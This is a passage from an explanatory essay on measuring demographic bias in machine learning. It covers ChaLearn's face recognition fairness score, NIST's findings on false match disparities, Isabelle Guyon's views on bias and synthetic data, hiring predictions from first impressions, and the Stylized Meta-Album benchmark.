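AUC averages over all thresholds, but a working system normally uses only one. Suppose every positive pair scores above 0.8 and the threshold is 0.5. No negative pair of light-skinned men scores above 0.4, but one in 100 negative pairs of dark-skinned women scores 0.6. Every positive pair outscores every negative pair, so the AUC is 1 for both groups and Bias is 0. Yet the system wrongly accepts one in 100 of the women's negative pairs and none of the men's. A threshold of 0.7 would prevent these errors, but real scores overlap, and there may be no threshold that suits every group.

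The averaging can also hide bias. If every group appears in every combination, the best group's AUC cancels out of the formula, and Bias is the highest average AUC among the four groups minus the lowest. A system could therefore have a Bias of 0 even if it performed worse for dark-skinned women than for others when they wore glasses, and better by the same amount when they did not.

Calling an attribute legitimate removes part of its effect from the score. A difference in errors between groups still counts if glasses cause more errors for one group than for another, but not if they cause the same errors for everyone and one group wears them more often. That is easier to defend for glasses than for age, which people can't change. ChaLearn acknowledges this and replies that causal inference can simulate a change in age, but this justifies only the calculation. A system could fail half of all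 people over 65 and still have no Bias, as long as it failed the four groups equally.

The organisers reply to such objections that their diagram expresses ethical views, which the public can examine and change through "democratic discussion". They argue that older fairness measures conflict with one another and offer no principled way to choose between them. Their reply is a good answer to the charge that they hid their assumptions, but it does not show that the assumptions were right. They also released the test labels, the scoring program and the winners' code, so a critic can count age as a proxy and recalculate the scores.

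### Bias in face recognition today

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition systems, mostly commercial ones, on millions of government photographs. It measures errors at a fixed threshold for each system. In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates often differed by factors below 3.

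NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, updated in December 2025, again reports much larger differences in false positives than in false negatives. False positives are more common for women, for African and Asian faces, and for the old and the very young, though with exceptions. One system wrongly matched about 1 in 16,000 pairs of Polish men aged 20 to 35 but 1 in 72 pairs of Nigerian women over 65, a rate more than 200 times as high. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reports that gaps persist in NIST's newer verification results.

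In both NIST's tests and the challenge, systems tended to confuse dark-skinned women with one another. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page attributes such errors to a shift in one group's similarity scores relative to another's, which CdtQin trained its network to avoid. But the challenge could not have detected everything NIST found. Its two skin colours do not distinguish East Asian faces from European ones, and its youngest age group combines children with adults as old as 34. Its test was also too small. NIST sets the threshold so that a system wrongly accepts 3 in 100,000 negative pairs overall, and that rate would have produced about 15 false positives across the challenge's four groups.

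Some developers have reduced the differences since 2019, and systems now vary widely. When NIST tested searches of a large database, one system's estimated false match rate was about 4 times as high for West African women as for Eastern European women, and another's was about 60 times as high. Whether a system is judged fair can also depend on the measure used. *Certifying fairness in face recognition* (Sanon, 2026) describes research by the company Fime and academic partners which found that no single measure reliably assesses demographic bias.

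False positives matter most when a system searches a database for a face, because each stored face adds another chance of a wrong match. At the rates in NIST's example, and assuming independent comparisons, searching 100 other people from the same group would produce a wrong match 0.6% of the time for the young Polish men and 75% of the time for the older Nigerian women. Operators can raise the threshold, but then they miss more true matches. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests in the United States linked to face recognition errors as of March 2026, mostly of Black people. It attributes them partly to the software and partly to how people used its results.

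## What Guyon has said about bias and how to evaluate it

In her own speeches, interviews and slides, Isabelle Guyon has said little about fairness between groups of people. She has said more about bias in data, usually as a cause of unreliable scientific results. Her most direct statements on fairness are in papers and book chapters she wrote with others, and her co-authors may have drafted those passages.

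### Her speech and interviews

In September 2021, Guyon accepted a BBVA Foundation award, shared with Vladimir Vapnik and Bernhard Schölkopf, for contributions to machine learning. In her *Acceptance speech* (2021), she named two great frontiers for AI research: putting AI "in the hands of the many", so that a powerful few cannot misuse it, and protecting data and using them properly. She said that she and her colleagues wanted to instil good practices "to reduce bias in data" and to prevent the irreproducible results that come from having too little data. She did not say what kinds of bias she meant or mention discrimination.

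Guyon talks about wide access to AI more often than about bias. In *Algorithms that learn and classify* (2020), a profile published by her university, Université Paris-Saclay, she accepted that people can misuse AI but thought they would probably use it better if as many as possible had access. She made a similar case to a Basque science magazine in Elhuyar's *Isabelle Guyon*. Public access to ChaLearn's data can both help and harm. Because the First Impressions clips and labels were public, Köchling and colleagues could rebuild two of the contest's systems and test them for discrimination, and a recruitment-software company could use the data to pre-train its product.

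Fairness comes up once in the abstract of *The Data-Centric Era*, Guyon's 2022 keynote at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. According to the abstract, researchers need good data and benchmarks to "stress test" models for fairness, reliability and protection against attacks. While preparing the talk, Guyon asked contributors to recommend important data sets and note the potential flaws of each. Vanschoren and Guyon also drew up an unfinished list of ten papers on data sets and benchmarks, three of which concern fairness or the harm that data sets can do. The list suggests that she considers the subject important, but it doesn't show what she thinks about it.

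She was more specific in the slides for a tutorial, *Competitions and Benchmarks*, where she distinguished three kinds of bias.

| Kind of bias | What goes wrong | Guyon's example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data contain too many or too few people from some groups | Face classification trained mostly on white men |
| Spurious dependency | Some variables offer a shortcut to the answer | Pets photographed indoors or outdoors |
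| Information bias | Preparing the data leaks the answer into the inputs | Using a patient's treatment to predict the diagnosis |

This list suits face recognition, where the usual worry is that the training data contain too few people from some groups. It leaves out the main problem with the First Impressions data, which is that the workers' answers are biased. Adding more African-American speakers would not help if workers continued to mark them down.

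### Predictive variables and causes

In her speech, Guyon also described how cancer research led her to study causality. She had been looking for the risk factors and symptoms that best characterise a disease. Both causes and consequences of a disease can predict it, she explained, but a treatment is effective only if it acts on a cause. For example, smoking and a persistent cough may both predict lung cancer, but giving up smoking lowers the risk and cough medicine does not.

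Her tutorial example of information bias involves the same distinction. Doctors choose a treatment after making a diagnosis, so the treatment is a consequence of the diagnosis and predicts it very well. A system that relies on the treatment will look accurate in a test but be useless for an undiagnosed patient.

The distinction also matters for fairness, because the correlation between gender and apparent extraversion does not show that gender influenced the workers. Guyon's speech did not apply her point to fairness. The organisers of the 2020 face recognition challenge based their fairness measure on causal reasoning, but there is no evidence that her work shaped it.

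### Synthetic data

Guyon proposes replacing confidential data with realistic synthetic data. She told Elhuyar that she and her colleagues had created many artificial medical records with generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces artificial examples and a second is trained to distinguish them from real ones. This leads the first network to produce more realistic examples. Companies that refused to release their data could instead release a model that generates similar data.

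She said the artificial records kept the statistical properties of the real ones without containing information about individuals. Students could train systems on them, but the records did not yet help researchers make real discoveries. She presented the records as a way to protect privacy, and they do not address bias. If doctors have diagnosed a disease less often in women than they should, a faithful copy of their records will contain the same error.

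Synthetic data can introduce new bias when it doesn't match the real data accurately. In *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data* (2021), Guyon, Karan Bhanot, Kristin Bennett and two others examined three published synthetic data sets and found that the data did not always represent subgroups of patients accurately.

### Should first impressions decide who gets an interview?

The strongest statement on fairness that Guyon has co-authored is in the 2020 study of the job-candidate challenge, where Escalante and colleagues write that employers should not base hiring decisions on apparent personality or first impressions. They conclude that such software is for examining interviewers' decisions and exposing possible biases, not for pre-screening applicants. Rather than deny someone an interview because of their face, a system should "explain why the biased human assessor denied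 the job interview".

Other parts of the study are hard to reconcile with this. Escalante and colleagues call the challenge's job-screening task a realistic scenario in which a recruiter needs reasons for a machine's recommendation. They write that recruitment could benefit from automated screening in some early stages, if applicants supply other material, such as a written CV, along with the video. They also expect that recruiters could estimate their assessors' bias and so select people more fairly, and that applicants could get coaching on how to present themselves.

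They answer that the challenge was about strangers' impressions, so it does not matter whether the labels match anyone's true personality. They write that the goal "at this stage" was to understand what lies behind biased judgements, not yet to reduce the bias. They concede that the speakers may not have intended their videos as job applications, and that a proper personality test has many more questions than the workers answered. They also say that engineers share responsibility for preventing unfair predictions, and want data providers and specialists to help identify the ethical problems.

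This is a good reason to collect biased labels, but a weaker reason to build a system that recommends candidates. A buyer can use a model that imitates biased assessors to expose them or to replace them, and its makers cannot control which. The 2017 systems were also poorly suited to exposing any one assessor, because they learned from a crowd of strangers and could only reproduce an average preference. Explaining why one interviewer rejected someone would require many of that interviewer's own decisions. The drawback of coaching is that it teaches applicants to satisfy assessors' preferences, including the unfair ones.

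Jacques Junior and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the 2020 study, are stricter about uses of the technology. They consider it unready for anything that determines people's opportunities, such as job interviews, because it is very likely inaccurate. They make no exception for the early stages of recruitment. They also warn that software that can infer people's personalities could threaten privacy and enable mass manipulation, although they see good uses for it in social robots, health care and education.

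The position that Guyon signed goes further in one respect than calling a system "not ready", which implies that a better system might be acceptable one day. If first impressions are a bad basis for hiring, they remain one even when a system predicts them perfectly.

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 allows software that selects or evaluates job applicants but classes it as high-risk. Its rules for such systems include checking the training data for bias and having human oversight. For data like First Impressions, a useful check would have to cover the workers' judgements as well as the mix of people in the clips.

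### Advice for organisers of challenges

Much of Guyon's recent work on evaluation is advice for people who run competitions. With Adrien Pavão and Evelyne Viegas, she edited *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2025), by Albrecht, Andreoletti and colleagues, and she co-wrote some of its chapters. In the one on data sets, Egele, Jacques Junior and colleagues (2024) warn that rushing to develop new models can lead to social discrimination.

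In *Challenge design roadmap*, a chapter on planning a competition, Escalante, Guyon and colleagues (2024) give more detailed advice. They tell organisers to ask whether they can guarantee that their data are free from bias, and to learn about bias if they know nothing about it. They also warn against reusing data without knowing in detail what the original purpose was. The First Impressions project reused data by presenting YouTube clips as job applications, though the organisers knew where the clips had come from.

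According to the chapter, the questions a challenge can investigate include whom a model might be unfair to and which populations it works less well for. The example is a contest on detecting toxic comments, in which teams had to consider bias against certain groups. Elsewhere, fairness mostly means fairness to the competitors. For instance, organisers can run every team's code on the same computers and avoid entry fees, so that wealthier teams have no advantage.

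The chapter recommends choosing one main question and one simple measure for scoring, because a combined score can favour one goal at the expense of another. But it allows several measures when a challenge has several goals. The 2020 face recognition challenge had two goals, accuracy and fairness. Its combined ranking would have rewarded useless but unbiased programs if the organisers had not also required a minimum accuracy.

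The chapter also has a rule of thumb for the size of a test. If the best system is likely to get a fraction E of the cases wrong, the test should have at least

N = 100 / E

examples. The system will then make about 100 errors. Chance typically shifts a count of 100 by about 10, its square root, so the measured error rate will usually be within about 10% of the true one.

To compare groups, organisers would need that many examples from each group, and neither of ChaLearn's two projects had enough. A version of the winning 2017 system misclassified 23% of clips when sorting them as above or below average. At that rate, the rule requires about 435 clips per group, but the test set had about 220 clips of African-American people and 60 of Asian people. At NIST's false positive rate of 3 in 100,000, the face verification test would have needed more than 3 million negative pairs per group, over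 six times as many as it had in total.

### Adding bias on purpose

A remedy for bias is hard to judge when nobody knows how much bias the data contain. Guyon and six co-authors avoid this problem in *Stylized Meta-Album* (Mussard, Gauffre et al., 2025) by adding a known amount of bias to the data.

They began with 12 collections of pictures, including birds, dogs, plants, aerial views and sports, with 20 classes in each. They used software to redraw the pictures in 20 styles taken from art and natural scenes. The software extracts numerical features from a picture and adjusts their average and spread to match those of an image in the chosen style. This changes the colours and textures but usually leaves the subject recognisable. As a check, they compared a classifier's accuracy on the redrawn and original pictures. Every style they chose preserved more than 80% of the original accuracy.

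Each combination of class and style forms a group, such as dark-eyed juncos (a North American bird) in a cloud style. Each collection has 400 groups, and there are 4,800 in all. Style stands in for a protected attribute such as gender or skin colour, because it should not affect the answer.

To add bias, the researchers chose K classes and K styles and matched each class with one dominant style. They kept all the training pictures in the dominant style but only a fraction μ of those in each of the other styles. The dominant style's share of a class is therefore

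1 / (1 + (K − 1)μ).

With two classes and μ = 5%, the share is 95%. If most junco pictures have a cloud style and most tern pictures have an abstract-painting style, a system can do well in training by recognising the style and ignoring the bird. The test pictures are balanced across styles, so such a system fails on cloud-style terns. The main score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the system does worst.

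Mussard and colleagues compared seven training methods on eight of the collections, with up to 12 classes and 12 styles. One was ordinary training, which minimises the average error. Another concentrated on the group with the largest error, and a third retrained on examples that had been difficult for the system. The other four only balanced the data, by dropping examples or changing how often they were used in training.

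Simple balancing remained competitive with the more elaborate methods, as earlier studies with only a few groups had found. But the ranking of the methods changed as the number of groups grew, so the best method for two groups may not be the best for many. The researchers report that having more classes and groups reduced bias even without a method to correct it. Their design may partly explain this, because with μ fixed at 5%, raising K from 2 to 12 lowers the dominant style's share from 95% to 65%, which makes style a much less reliable shortcut.

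Having many groups also makes worst-group accuracy less trustworthy, because some group is likely to score badly by chance. Suppose a system is 80% accurate for every group, and the test has 50 pictures of each. On average, the worst of four groups will score about 74%, and the worst of 144 groups about 64%. Mussard and colleagues therefore suggest averaging the accuracy of the M worst groups when choosing a system's settings. They still judged the finished systems by the single worst group, and their method gave better results by that measure when there were many groups.

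They acknowledge that styles cannot capture the full complexity of gender or race, which often affect outcomes indirectly. They recommend using the collection to compare methods, but not as the sole basis for a product. Its labels are also more reliable than many labels about people, because changing the style of a junco's image doesn't change the bird's species. A method that succeeds here ignores a misleading shortcut, but it might still reproduce the prejudices of the First Impressions workers. To test for that, researchers would have to bias the labels too, for example by giving birds in one style lower scores than the same birds in another.
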